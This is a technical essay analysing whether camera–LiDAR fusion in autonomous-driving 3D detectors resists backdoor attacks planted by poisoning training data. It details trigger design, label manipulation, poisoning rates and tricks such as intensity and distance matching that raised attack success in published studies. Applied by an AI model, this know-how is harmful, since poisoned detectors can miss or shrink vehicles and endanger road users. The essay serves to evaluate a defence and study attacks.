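# Whether camera–LiDAR fusion limits backdoors in 3D object detection

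## How fused detectors and backdoors work

3D object detection means finding the cars, pedestrians and cyclists around a vehicle and estimating each one's position, size and heading. Driving systems often use cameras and LiDAR (laser) scanners for this. Each kind of sensor input is a modality, and a fused detector is a neural network that takes both modalities and outputs a 3D box around every object it finds. The network learns from labelled recordings, and anyone who supplies some of them can tamper with those. If the tampering plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain pattern or object is in view, the model has a backdoor, and the pattern or object is its trigger. It seems plausible that a second sensor would limit the damage, because an attacker who alters one sensor's data leaves the other's intact. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the network combines the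 two modalities.

### What the two sensors record

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. One rotation gives a point cloud, a list of points that each have three coordinates and a value for the strength of the reflection. The usual example is KITTI, a dataset of street recordings from in and around Karlsruhe. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) describes the recording car, a station wagon with four cameras and a 64-beam scanner that turned ten times a second and collected about 120,000 points per turn. The larger nuScenes dataset, introduced in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras around the car and a sparser 32-beam scanner. The points thin out quickly with distance. A labelled object in nuScenes can contain as many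 as 12,000 points at 3 metres, but only about 100 at 80 metres.

A camera image records colour but not distance. KITTI's images have about half a million pixels after correction for lens distortion and cover only the view ahead, while the 120,000 LiDAR points are spread over the full circle, so the image is far denser. The image also helps separate objects that are hard to tell apart by shape alone. *EPNet* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows closely packed white and yellow chairs whose shapes are so alike that a detector using only the point cloud places its boxes chaotically among them. But glare, darkness or an obstruction can spoil an image.

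For each object, the detector outputs a class, a confidence score and a box. Seven numbers define the box: three for position, three for length, width and height, and one for yaw, the heading angle seen from above. KITTI's labels leave out the other two angles, assuming they are close to zero.

To combine the sensors, a system has to know which pixel shows the spot that a given LiDAR point came from. Calibration supplies this. Geiger and colleagues write the projection of a LiDAR point $x$ to an image point $y$ in camera $i$ as

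$$y = P^{(i)}_{rect}\, R^{(0)}_{rect}\, T^{cam}_{velo}\, x$$

$T^{cam}_{velo}$ first moves the point from the scanner's coordinates to those of a reference camera, $R^{(0)}_{rect}$ then applies a small rotation that lines the cameras up, and $P^{(i)}_{rect}$ projects the result onto the image. Dividing the first two of the product's three components by the third gives the pixel's column and row.

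Take a point 20 m ahead of the scanner, 3 m to its left and 1 m below it. KITTI's scanner sits 1.73 m above the road, so the point is 0.73 m up, roughly where another car's headlamp would be. Padhy (2019), in *How to use the KITTI 3D object detection methods*, posted the full calibration file for one KITTI frame, and its matrices give the following for the left colour camera:

- scanner coordinates (forward, left, up): (20, 3, −1)
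- after $T^{cam}_{velo}$ (right, down, forward): (−2.85, 1.22, 19.73)
- after $R^{(0)}_{rect}$: (−2.99, 1.17, 19.72)
- after $P^{(2)}_{rect}$: (9907.9, 4249.3, 19.72)
- after the division: column 502.4, row 215.5

The image column is approximately the sideways offset times the focal length in pixels (721.5), divided by the depth, plus the column of the image centre (609.6). This gives column 500. The remaining two pixels are there because the colour camera sits 6 cm to the side of the reference camera.

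The division discards depth, so all points on the same line of sight, whether at 10 m or 60 m, land on the same pixel. A LiDAR point can therefore be projected to a specific pixel, but the reverse mapping gives only a ray. Designers of fused detectors have handled this asymmetry in quite different ways.

### Where the sensors meet

The older approach starts from the LiDAR points and attaches image information to them. *MVX-Net* (Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel, 2019) adds image features to the input of VoxelNet, a LiDAR-only detector that sorts points into small cells of space (voxels). A network already trained to find objects in 2D images turns the photograph into a feature map, which holds a list of numbers summarising what each part of the image shows. MVX-Net projects every LiDAR point onto this map, takes the 512 numbers at that location, compresses them to 16 and appends them to the seven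 numbers that describe the point. VoxelNet then runs much as before. On KITTI's moderate-difficulty objects, the average precision for 3D boxes (a score explained further on) rose from 65.7 to 73.3. A variant that attaches image features to occupied voxels instead of points reached 72.2.

EPNet also works point by point, but it lets the network turn the image down. Huang and colleagues first sample the image feature $F_I$ at the projected position, blending neighbouring pixels where the position falls between them. The network then computes a weight from this feature and the point's own LiDAR feature $F_P$:

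$$w = \sigma(\mathcal{W}\tanh(\mathcal{U}F_P + \mathcal{V}F_I)), \qquad F_{LI} = F_P \,\|\, wF_I$$

Here $\mathcal{W}$, $\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1, and $\|$ concatenates the two feature vectors. EPNet always leaves the LiDAR feature unchanged but scales the image feature by $w$, to suppress the image where bad light or an obstruction makes it misleading. It repeats this operation at several scales.

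*Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that learns which positions in the sparse 3D data matter most. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on backdoors planted through the camera image, says that the network's camera–LiDAR version, Focals Conv-F, adds camera features only to the LiDAR features it rates as important.

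In all of these designs, the image enters the 3D computation through LiDAR points, so a small pattern in the image can lose most of its pixels before reaching that computation. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) calculate in *BEVFusion* that, with a 32-beam scanner, less than 5% of the camera features match a LiDAR point, and the network drops the rest. To avoid this loss, they have each sensor contribute separately to a shared bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a map of the ground around the car seen from above.

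LiDAR features already have positions, so the network only has to flatten them vertically to place them on this grid. Camera features lack depth, so BEVFusion has the network estimate, for each feature pixel, a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It then places a copy of the feature at each distance along the pixel's ray, scaled by that distance's probability. Six cameras with feature maps of 32 by 88 produce about two million copies per frame. The network pools the copies that fall into the same grid cell, concatenates the camera and LiDAR maps, and passes the result through convolutional layers that can correct small misalignments caused by wrong depth estimates. The camera can thus contribute features where the LiDAR recorded nothing.

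In a comparison on the nuScenes test set, the fused detector BEVFusion scored 70.2 mAP, the LiDAR-only detector CenterPoint 60.3, and the camera-only detector BEVFormer 44.5. On ordinary data, then, LiDAR alone is much more accurate than cameras alone.

Detectors with a shared grid differ in how they fill it and how they combine the two sensors' maps. *GraphBEV++* (2026) describes two ways to move image features onto a grid. One spreads them along rays, as described above, and the other uses learned queries, one per grid cell, to collect features from the images. *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2024) uses such queries for both sensors, so neither map depends on an explicit depth estimate. It also takes a weighted average of the maps instead of joining them side by side, with the relative weight of camera and LiDAR learned for each feature channel.

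Detectors can also fuse camera and LiDAR data through object queries, without a common map. An object query is a list of numbers that stands for one possible object at some 3D location. Wang and colleagues describe how each query in FUTR3D samples features from the camera images and the LiDAR map, and the network then predicts an object from those features. This method combines the sensor data once per candidate object, rather than once per point or grid cell.

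In late fusion, a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each produce their own boxes, and a fixed rule merges them. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, gives the typical matching rule, which projects the LiDAR box into the image and treats the two boxes as one object if their overlap exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The designer decides whether to keep a box that only one detector found, which is the more cautious choice, or discard it.

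Of these designs, the BEV grid appears most often in recent papers. *BEVDilation* (2025) proposes a version centred on LiDAR, and *FastBEVFusion* (2026) proposes one that runs at 50 frames per second. Shahbaz and Agarwal (2026), in *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection on TUMTraf*, entered a BEV detector in a 2026 competition, where it merged images from three roadside cameras with a point cloud from roadside and vehicle scanners. Object queries are still used, but mostly alongside the grid. *MambaFusion* (2026) uses both, with 300 queries that its network refines over six layers. These few papers may not be representative, and they don't show what carmakers install. However, the three detectors that Chaturvedi and colleagues attacked, MVX-Net, EPNet and Focals Conv-F, all date from 2022 or earlier and attach image features to LiDAR points, so the results are only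 indirect evidence about BEV detectors.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Training a detector takes a lot of labelled data, and developers do not collect all of it themselves. *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, describes how this gives attackers opportunities to tamper with training. Companies use public datasets, accept recordings from car owners (who often draw the bounding boxes too), and hire outside firms to do the training. The paper studies an attacker who is one of many data suppliers and has no access to the training process or to anyone else's clean data.

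The attacker first inserts the trigger into some labelled scenes. In an image, this means overwriting a patch of pixels, which Chaturvedi and colleagues write as $x' = tr \odot m + x \odot (1-m)$, where $tr$ is the trigger pattern and the mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. In a point cloud, it means adding a cluster of points like those a real object, such as a cardboard box, would produce. The attacker then changes the label so that the box for the car carrying the trigger is too small or in the wrong place, and adds the altered scenes to the dataset with everyone else's. The developer trains the model as usual and tests it on clean scenes, where it does well. The backdoor has no visible effect until somebody drives or parks a car carrying the trigger in front of a vehicle that runs the model.

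As a formula, let $x_L$ be the LiDAR scan, $x_C$ the camera image, $y$ the correct boxes, and let a tilde mark the attacker's version of each. Training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(\tilde{x}_L,\tilde{x}_C,\tilde{y})\in D_{back}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_L,\tilde{x}_C),\tilde{y}\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x_L,x_C,y)\in D_{clean}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_L,x_C),y\big)$$

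where $f_\theta$ is the detector and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its boxes are from the label. Chaturvedi and colleagues state the objective for a camera-only trigger, in which case $\tilde{x}_L$ is just the untouched scan; a LiDAR-only trigger swaps the roles.

This expression is the developer's usual loss summed over a dataset that contains poisoned samples, so ordinary training minimises it. Splitting the sum in two shows what the network is learning. The sum over $D_{back}$ falls when the network gives the attacker's boxes for scenes with the trigger. The sum over $D_{clean}$ falls when it gives correct boxes for all other scenes, which keeps the backdoor dormant. A network can minimise both sums only by learning to recognise the trigger.

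The balance between the sums depends on the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. In their main experiments, Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15% of the training data, which would be about 557 of the 3,712 frames in KITTI's usual training split. This is rather a lot for an attacker who is assumed to control only a few samples.

Two other attacks, adversarial examples and sensor spoofing, can look the same as a backdoor to someone watching from the roadside. An attacker can create an adversarial example without access to training, by searching for a change to the input that causes a model trained on clean data to make a mistake. Sensor spoofing corrupts the measurement itself, for instance with laser signals that make the LiDAR record points where there is no object. Khan and colleagues treat spoofing, adversarial examples and poisoning as separate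 types of attack.

A sticker on a car door could be a trigger or an adversarial pattern. Researchers can tell which by showing the same scene to a model trained on clean data. If the clean model detects the car properly and the suspect model does not, the suspect model's training caused the failure. A bulky trigger changes the shape of the car and could slightly impair a clean model's detection too, so a careful experiment would also run the clean model on triggered scenes. In its main comparison, BadFusion gives the clean model's score only for scenes without the trigger.

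### What attackers aim for, and how papers score it

The two attack goals that matter most for detectors are resizing and disappearance. In a resizing attack, the model puts a box of the wrong size around the object, usually one that is too small. In a disappearance attack, the model misses the object altogether. Zhang and colleagues point out that a car that fails to detect the vehicle in front may hit it from behind.

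To make a detector miss a vehicle, Chaturvedi and colleagues moved the vehicle's box in the training label, nearer to or farther from the true position. They found that the model stopped reporting the vehicle after this training. They report that deleting the box works poorly, which they attribute to a deleted box contributing nothing to the loss. That explanation may be too simple, because training generally penalizes detectors for reporting objects where the label has none.

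The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the intended error occurs when the trigger is present. Chaturvedi and colleagues count the boxes that shrink for resizing and the boxes that vanish for disappearance. Their definition of resizing has no minimum shrinkage, so a high ASR could mean that the boxes became dangerously small or only a little smaller.

Evaluators therefore need mean average precision (mAP). To compute it, they rank the detector's boxes by confidence and go down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that match a real object) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over object classes. Clean mAP is the score on scenes without the trigger, and poisoned mAP is the score on scenes with it. An attacker wants a high attack success rate (ASR), a low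 poisoned mAP, and a clean mAP close to that of a model without the backdoor, since a drop in clean mAP might alert the developer.

The two datasets define a match differently, and the difference is large for resizing attacks. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*, KITTI's official benchmark page, lists 7,481 training and 7,518 test samples, scored by the overlap of 3D boxes. The test labels are not public, so researchers usually divide the training samples into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. Overlap is the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the volume they cover together. Sindagi and colleagues required an overlap of at least 0.7. A box with the right centre and heading but 12% too small in each dimension has an overlap of 0.88³, or about 0.68, so it fails. When they raised the requirement to 0.8, MVX-Net's score fell from 73.3 to 33.2.

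In nuScenes, a predicted box matches if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground. The thresholds are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and mAP averages over them. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule partly to separate detection from size and orientation. So a backdoor that halves every box but leaves its centre and confidence unchanged would ruin poisoned mAP on KITTI but not change it on nuScenes. The damage would show only in the separate size errors and in NDS, the dataset's combined score, which *MambaFusion* describes as weighing mAP together with errors in position, scale, orientation and velocity.

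## The argument that a second sensor protects the detector

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues presented the first study of backdoors in LiDAR detectors and suggested that a camera could protect a detector from them. They attacked PIXOR, a detector that takes only the point cloud as input. They added a cluster of points to the roofs of some cars in the training data and deleted those cars' boxes from the labels, so that PIXOR would learn to miss any car with such an object on top. To pick the spot on the roof, they trained their own detector with the same architecture and searched for the position where the cluster changed the car's features most.

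They poisoned 14% of the training samples with a ball-shaped cluster 0.4 m in radius. On KITTI scenes, PIXOR then missed 92% of the cars carrying the ball, against 74% when the ball sat at a random spot on the roof. For a physical test, they put a cargo bag measuring 1.1 by 0.8 by 0.5 m on the roof of a black Honda sedan and drove a car with a 64-beam LiDAR towards it, from 30 m away to 5 m. A model poisoned at the same rate missed the sedan in 96% of 187 frames. Without the bag, its recall was only 6 percentage points below a clean model's. (Deleting the boxes clearly worked on PIXOR, whatever the trouble with it in the BadFusion experiments.)

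Zhang and colleagues call sensor fusion a straightforward defence, since a camera or radar might still detect the car, but they did not test it. They tested adding correctly labelled cars with assorted objects on their roofs to the training data, which lowered the attack success rate only from 94% to 77%. They also warn that an attacker could target all the sensors, for instance with a trigger that combines the roof object with a coloured sticker.

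Khan and colleagues count 16 of the 48 attack papers in their survey as proposing fusion as a defence, and they note that such papers often give no evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

### What the argument assumes

For a trigger in the LiDAR data, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The trigger reaches only the LiDAR.
2. The camera image still shows the car.
3. The detector's output depends on the image as well as on the point cloud.
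4. Training has not taught the detector to override the image when the trigger is present.
5. Therefore the detector still finds the car.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the general belief behind this argument, which is that if an attacker leaves at least one sensor alone, some possible fusion algorithm can always rely on that sensor. This is true, but it only means that such an algorithm exists. A developer who trains on poisoned data gets one particular algorithm, which need not rely on the untouched sensor.

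In a purely digital attack, the trigger reaches only the LiDAR, because the attacker edits the point cloud and leaves the image file alone. But the altered label belongs to the whole scene, so the camera side of the network trains on it too. A physical trigger, such as a cargo bag on a car's roof, is also visible to the camera. That may not matter much if no poisoned training image contained the bag, since the camera side would not have learned to treat it as a trigger. But an attacker who records real cars with real bags puts the trigger in both sensors' training data. An object can also defeat both sensors without any poisoning. Cao and colleagues computed shapes for objects such as traffic cones that made camera–LiDAR systems miss them in more than 90% of cases.

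In daylight and at short range, the image usually still shows the car, but an attacker can choose the time and place and may prefer a dark road. The image can also show that there is a car in a certain direction, but it is a poor guide to the car's distance or length, which matters for resizing attacks. If the trigger is in the image instead, the detector has to rely on the point cloud, which is sparse at a distance. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026) describes one frame in which a car at 14 m has about 2,000 LiDAR points and a car at 63 m has 39.

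A fused detector's output depends to some extent on the image. Image features raised MVX-Net's average precision by more than seven points, so they must have affected its boxes. But that gain came on ordinary scenes, where the point cloud also indicates a car. It doesn't show whether the image would be enough for the detector to report a car when the LiDAR features count strongly against one.

### Why joint training breaks the argument

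The assumption that training has not taught the detector to override the image fails when the developer trains one network on both sensors together. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, a paper on a LiDAR backdoor that imitates a reflective plate on a car's rear window, write down the training objective for this case. In the notation used earlier, it involves two kinds of sample:

$$(x_L,\;x_C)\;\to\;y \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\tilde{x}_L,\;x_C)\;\to\;\tilde{y}$$

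The clean image $x_C$ comes with the correct label $y$ in clean scenes and with the attacker's label $\tilde{y}$ in poisoned ones. The photographs can differ, as long as nothing in them shows which scenes are poisoned. The network can then tell poisoned scenes from clean ones only by the trigger in the point cloud.

The consequence is easy to calculate for a simplified detector that outputs one number $p$, the probability that there is a car at a given spot. Suppose there is a car there in every sample. The label is 1 if the car's box is in place and 0 if the attacker has deleted it. Training minimises the usual logarithmic loss, $-\ln p$ for a label of 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a label of 0. Let $\rho$ be the share of cars that carry the trigger.

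If the detector had only the image, it would have to give cars with and without the trigger the same $p$, and its average loss would be

$$-(1-\rho)\ln p-\rho\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 1-\rho$. Take $\rho = 0.1$, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues used (they put the trigger on two thirds of the vehicles in 14% of the samples). Then:

- A detector that has only the image does best with $p = 0.9$, at a loss of 0.325.
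- A detector that always follows the image and outputs 0.99 for every car has a loss of 0.470.
- A detector that outputs 0.99 for cars without the trigger and 0.01 for cars with it has a loss of 0.010.

So the detector that the fusion argument calls for has the highest loss, and the backdoored one has by far the lowest.

One might still expect training to compromise by giving the camera a little less weight in general. To see why it need not, write the detector as

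$$p=\sigma(a\,s_C+b\,s_L+k\,t)$$

where $s_C$ and $s_L$ are the evidence for a car in the image and the point cloud, $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $a$, $b$ and $k$ are weights that training adjusts. Triggered cars, with their label of 0, push all three weights down. The other cars are nine times as numerous, and they push $a$ and $b$ back up as soon as their own scores drop. They have no effect on $k$, because $t$ is 0 for them. Nothing stops $k$ from falling until it outweighs the other two terms. If the image contributes 3, the point cloud 4 and the trigger −12, then $p$ is 0.999 for an ordinary car and 0.007 for a triggered one.

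The image contributes 3 in both cases. A fused detector can therefore benefit from its camera in normal use and still fail to detect the car when the trigger appears.

A resizing attack works in the same way, except that the trigger shifts the predicted dimensions instead of the score. The calculation also applies to a camera-only trigger if the sensors are swapped. It holds whether the network joins the sensors at points, grid cells or object queries, as long as the trigger can influence the final output. EPNet may even give the attack a shortcut, because it computes the weight of each image feature partly from the LiDAR feature at the same point. Training could in principle make a LiDAR trigger reduce that weight, though this is a guess from the formula.

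This shows which solution has the lowest loss, but it does not show that training finds that solution, since a real network is not given a variable $t$ and has to discover the trigger among some 120,000 points. However, Chaturvedi and colleagues report in *MOBA* a resizing ASR of 96% against MVX-Net with a trigger in the point cloud only.

### When the backdoor takes hold

The network can learn the trigger only if the trigger survives preprocessing. Many LiDAR detectors keep only a limited number of points per cell, which can thin out a small cluster. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026), a backdoor that makes LiDAR detectors report pedestrians and cyclists as cars, addresses this by inserting four slightly shifted copies of each of its 250 trigger points. Across the settings tested, the median success rate was 33% with four copies and 17% when only half of the points were inserted. Real objects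 also return fewer points when they are farther away, so *MOBA* adjusts the trigger's point count to the distance. When Chaturvedi and colleagues left out this step, the ASR at medium range fell from 80% to 30%.

The network also needs enough capacity to represent the trigger separately from ordinary shapes. Zhang and colleagues attacked two LiDAR-only detectors at the same 14% poisoning rate. They reached an attack success rate of 83% on PointPillars, which sorts points into vertical columns, but only 63% on VoxelNet. They suspect that VoxelNet's data augmentation, which randomly varies the training scenes, helped it learn more robust features. Adding an image branch probably wouldn't leave a network with too little capacity for a backdoor, but it could change how easily the network learns the trigger.

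Finally, the attacker must poison enough samples. On PIXOR, the attack success rate was above 50% at a poisoning rate of 2% and above 70% at 6%. Parsons and Li altered just 16 of 3,260 training frames, and PointPillars then misclassified 73% of the triggered pedestrians and cyclists as cars. Some of that effect may not be learned, because a randomly shaped ball disrupted just as many detections in total. Covering a pedestrian with 1,000 extra points may do much of the damage by itself.

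Parsons and Li also left every label correct, a case the derivation above does not cover. Their poisoned samples show cars labeled "car", so training never pairs the image of a pedestrian with the label "car". A fused detector might resist this kind of attack better than it resists an attack with false labels, but Parsons and Li attacked only LiDAR detectors.

### Late fusion with a clean camera branch

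The argument is stronger if the camera and LiDAR detectors are trained separately. *CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020), a late-fusion method, combines existing camera and LiDAR detectors without retraining either. A developer could therefore use a camera detector that somebody trained on a separate, clean dataset. The attacker's labels have never influenced that detector, so a trigger in the point cloud cannot affect its boxes. Zhang and colleagues seem to have a similar design in mind, since they mention aggregating the perception results of all the sensors. Such systems also exist outside the laboratory. Cao and colleagues describe two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, that merge the sensors' results by hard-coded rules.

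The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that late fusion, which keeps the camera and LiDAR networks separate, cannot combine the detailed features inside them, and that this limits how accurate it can become.

The attack can also affect the camera branch, even though it is separate. The dataset that Beuck and colleagues use has only 3D labels, so they project each 3D box into the image to get a label for the camera detector. If the attacker deletes a 3D box, the camera detector loses that label too. The harm should be small if the attacker edited the point clouds but not the images. The unlabelled cars would then look like all the others to the camera detector, and by the calculation above it would give each car a probability of about 0.9, which still counts as a detection. But if the training images show real bags on car roofs, the camera detector can learn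 the same backdoor as the LiDAR detector.

If the camera branch is clean, how much it helps depends on the merging rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the LiDAR branch misses 5% of ordinary cars and 95% of triggered ones, that the camera branch misses 20% of both, and that their errors are independent. A system that keeps a detection from either branch misses a triggered car only if both branches miss it, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A system that requires both branches to agree detects a triggered car with probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, so it misses 96% of them.

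| System | Ordinary cars missed | Triggered cars missed |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR branch alone | 5% | 95% |
| Camera branch alone | 20% | 20% |
| Keep a box from either branch | 1% | 19% |
| Keep a box only if both branches agree | 24% | 96% |

Even with the lenient rule, the trigger raises the share of missed cars from 1% to 19%. The system in effect becomes a camera-only detector for triggered cars. On a dark road where the camera misses 60% of cars, the system would miss 57% of the triggered ones.

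It is a strong assumption that the camera and LiDAR branches make errors independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) warns against taking independence for granted even when networks use different data sources, although its experiments did not involve real cameras and LiDAR. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that a calibration fault can misalign the sensors while each one still appears healthy. However, correlation makes little difference for triggered cars, because the LiDAR branch misses nearly all of them anyway. With these numbers, the lenient rule misses between 15% and 20% of triggered cars however the errors are related. Correlation matters more for ordinary cars, where the rule could miss anywhere from 0 to 5%.

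The lenient rule lets through more false alarms. If the LiDAR branch reports a nonexistent object once in 100 frames and the camera branch does so twice, in different places, a system that keeps every box has three false ones per 100 frames. At ten frames a second, that is about one every three seconds, and any of them could make the car brake unnecessarily. The strict rule would remove almost all of them. A designer can raise the confidence that the camera branch needs before its box counts, but the branch then misses more real cars, and the 19% goes up.

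A late-fusion system can keep a camera detection only if it has a 3D box to go with it, and not every system can supply one. CLOCs uses a 2D camera detector and only rescores boxes that the LiDAR detector has proposed. For each overlapping pair of boxes, a small network receives their overlap in the image, the two confidence scores and the distance of the LiDAR box. The network cannot recognise a trigger from these four numbers, which gives some protection. Pang and colleagues designed CLOCs so that it can keep a car that only the LiDAR detector found, but it cannot add one that the LiDAR detector never proposed. The camera therefore cannot restore a car if a LiDAR disappearance attack removes every proposal for it. However, because the system considers tens of thousands of candidates per frame, the backdoor might leave a low-scoring box on the car, and a confident camera match could then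 raise the score enough to keep it. An experiment would be needed to find out whether this happens.

A resizing attack can get through fusion even when the camera branch works perfectly. In CLOCs, as Beuck and colleagues explain, the final box takes its shape from the LiDAR detector, and fusion changes only its score. If the backdoor makes that box too small, the camera branch can still detect the car and so raise the confidence of a box with the wrong dimensions. A matching rule that compares outlines in the image may not catch the error. For example, a car 4 m long might be seen from directly behind, with its rear end 20 m away. If the backdoor halves the box's length around its centre, the rear of the box moves 1 m farther away, and its outline shrinks to about 20/21 of its original width and height. The two outlines still overlap by about 0.91, well above an example threshold of 0.5,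 but the following vehicle has 1 m less room than the box indicates.

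## Triggers placed only in the point cloud

MOBA, the backdoor that imitates a reflective plate on a car's rear window, provides the most direct test of whether a camera protects a jointly trained detector. Chaturvedi and colleagues trained MVX-Net on poisoned point clouds and labels but left the images unchanged. They then tested it on recordings of a real car carrying a real sign. MVX-Net drew undersized boxes around the car about as often as detectors with no camera. When they trained it to miss the car entirely, it did so less often than a LiDAR-only detector, but the camera may or may not be the reason.

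### How the experiment worked

The attacker in this scenario alters part of a public dataset and re-releases it without knowing which detector anyone will train on it. Chaturvedi and colleagues used KITTI's 3,712 training scenes and, in their main experiments, a poisoning rate of 15%. In the poisoned scenes, they added a flat patch of simulated LiDAR points to a car's rear window, where the patch stands out because glass returns few points. They changed the size of the car's box in the label for a resizing attack and deleted the box for a disappearance attack. MVX-Net therefore trained on ordinary photographs of these cars paired with false labels, and joint training on such pairs rewards a network for overriding the camera.

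The researchers recorded all the test data themselves, using a LiDAR mounted above a camera as in KITTI. They collected about 500 pairs of images and point clouds from various distances and angles. The sign on the car was about the size of an A4 sheet and looked like a "Baby on Board" notice. MVX-Net had learned the trigger from simulated points and now had to recognise it in real points from a different scanner.

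A backdoor can easily fail at that step. The strength of a LiDAR reflection depends on the surface and the angle at which the beam hits it. Polished metal acts like a mirror and returns a strong echo only when the beam arrives almost head-on. A matte surface scatters light in all directions, so its echo varies less with the angle. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore chose a matte coating, titanium dioxide. Because the angle of each beam isn't known when editing a recorded scene, they averaged a standard formula for rough surfaces over all angles and gave the simulated points the resulting intensity.

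The number of points also has to match the distance. The gap between neighbouring beams doubles both horizontally and vertically when the distance doubles, so a sign that returns 96 points at 10 m returns about 24 at 20 m and 6 at 40 m. If the attacker pasted the same 96 points into every scene, the network would learn a dense patch that the real sign wouldn't produce at 40 m.

MVX-Net's resizing ASR was 95.91% with both adjustments, 81.63% without the modelled intensities and 79.59% without the distance adjustment. The intensities may not have to be accurate, since random ones gave 91.83%, although a fixed value of 0.5 for every point gave 79.59%. The averaged formula yields a single value for the whole sign, so it differs from the fixed setting only in that value. Random intensities may have done well because they trained the network to recognise the patch by its shape, whatever its brightness.

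Without the modelled intensities, the ASR fell by 37 percentage points on two of the LiDAR-only detectors, PointPillars and SECOND (another detector that sorts points into voxels), compared with 14 on MVX-Net and 10 on VoxelNet.

### The fused detector beside its LiDAR-only relative

VoxelNet is the natural comparison, because MVX-Net is essentially VoxelNet with image features added to its input. The extended version of the paper, in which Chaturvedi and colleagues vary the poisoning rate and the attack goal for both detectors, gives these success rates:

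| Attack | Poisoning rate | VoxelNet (LiDAR only) | MVX-Net (camera and LiDAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 5% | 70% | 65% |
| Resizing | 10% | 90% | 69% |
| Resizing | 15% | 93.87% | 95.91% |
| Disappearance | 15% | 95.33% | 58.33% |

At 15% poisoning, the camera gave no visible protection against resizing. MVX-Net had the highest ASR of the four detectors, and its poisoned mAP was 4.80%, compared with 9.45% for VoxelNet. This is to be expected, because a car's length is hard to judge from an image.

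MVX-Net may have learned the backdoor without any change to its image network. Chaturvedi and colleagues froze that network's weights during training in their *BadFusion* experiments. If they did the same for MOBA, the poisoned labels never altered the image features, and the layers that process the combined data learned the backdoor by themselves. A clean image network inside a jointly trained detector would then be a much weaker safeguard than a late-fusion system's separate clean camera detector.

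The two-point difference between the detectors means little, though, because each score probably rests on about 49 samples rather than 500, so the detectors differ by a single sample. Many of the published percentages are multiples of 1/49. For example, 95.91% fits 47 out of 49, and 93.87% fits 46 out of 49. In a test by viewing angle, the success rates of 91.67%, 88.88% and 96.42% fit 11 out of 12, 8 out of 9 and 27 out of 28, which add up to 46 out of 49. A result of 47 out of 49 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 99%, and the true uncertainty is larger because frames of the same car resemble each other. These results rule out strong protection against resizing, but not a modest effect.

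The gap at 10% poisoning is harder to attribute to the choice of test frames, because with 49 samples, 69% and 90% would be about 34 and 44 successes. The image features may make the trigger harder to learn, so that MVX-Net needs more poisoned examples, but then there should also be a clear gap at 5%, where the detectors differ by only five percentage points. Training also involves chance, in the network's starting weights and in the choice of scenes to poison. Chaturvedi and colleagues give one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs. MVX-Net's results of 65%, 69% and 96% look uneven enough that a second run might change them.

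A camera should help most against disappearance attacks, because the image still shows the car. In the simplified detector used earlier, the point cloud contributed 4 to the score and the image 3, so the trigger had to outweigh 7 instead of the 4 it would face without the image. A network that trains for a limited time on a limited number of poisoned cars might learn a response to the trigger strong enough to outweigh 4 but not always 7. MVX-Net's ASR of 58.33%, against 95.33% for VoxelNet, fits this account.

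Another possible explanation is how the labels were changed. In *BadFusion*, the same group moved boxes because they had found that deleting them works poorly, and MVX-Net then lost 90% to 95% of the cars carrying a trigger in the image, although the point cloud still showed them. For MOBA, they went back to deleting boxes, so the 58% may reflect that choice rather than any help from the camera. Deletion worked well on VoxelNet, which counts against this explanation. But the MVX-Net described in *BadFusion* also encodes its voxels differently from the original VoxelNet, so the two detectors may differ in more than the camera. Training MVX-Net on the same poisoned data with its image features blanked out would separate these explanations.

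The 58% also doesn't show that the camera preserved safe detection of the other 42% of cars, because the mAP on triggered scenes fell by 99.77%. If MVX-Net had still reported those cars and placed their boxes well, its mAP could have been as high as about 42%. A value near zero means either that hardly any of the remaining boxes overlapped a real car enough to count, or that false boxes with higher confidence far outnumbered them. The backdoor may have displaced or shrunk many boxes that it failed to remove. A following vehicle might still brake for a box that is half a metre off, but not for one in the next lane, and neither score distinguishes the two.

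### What counts as a successful attack

Chaturvedi and colleagues define the ASR as the percentage of triggered samples in which the backdoor activates, but for resizing they also define it as "the proportion by which the bounding box sizes are reduced". The 95.91% result could therefore mean either that nearly all boxes came out smaller or that boxes lost nearly all of their size on average. The reported rates are multiples of 1/49, which favours the first reading, a count of boxes that shrank.

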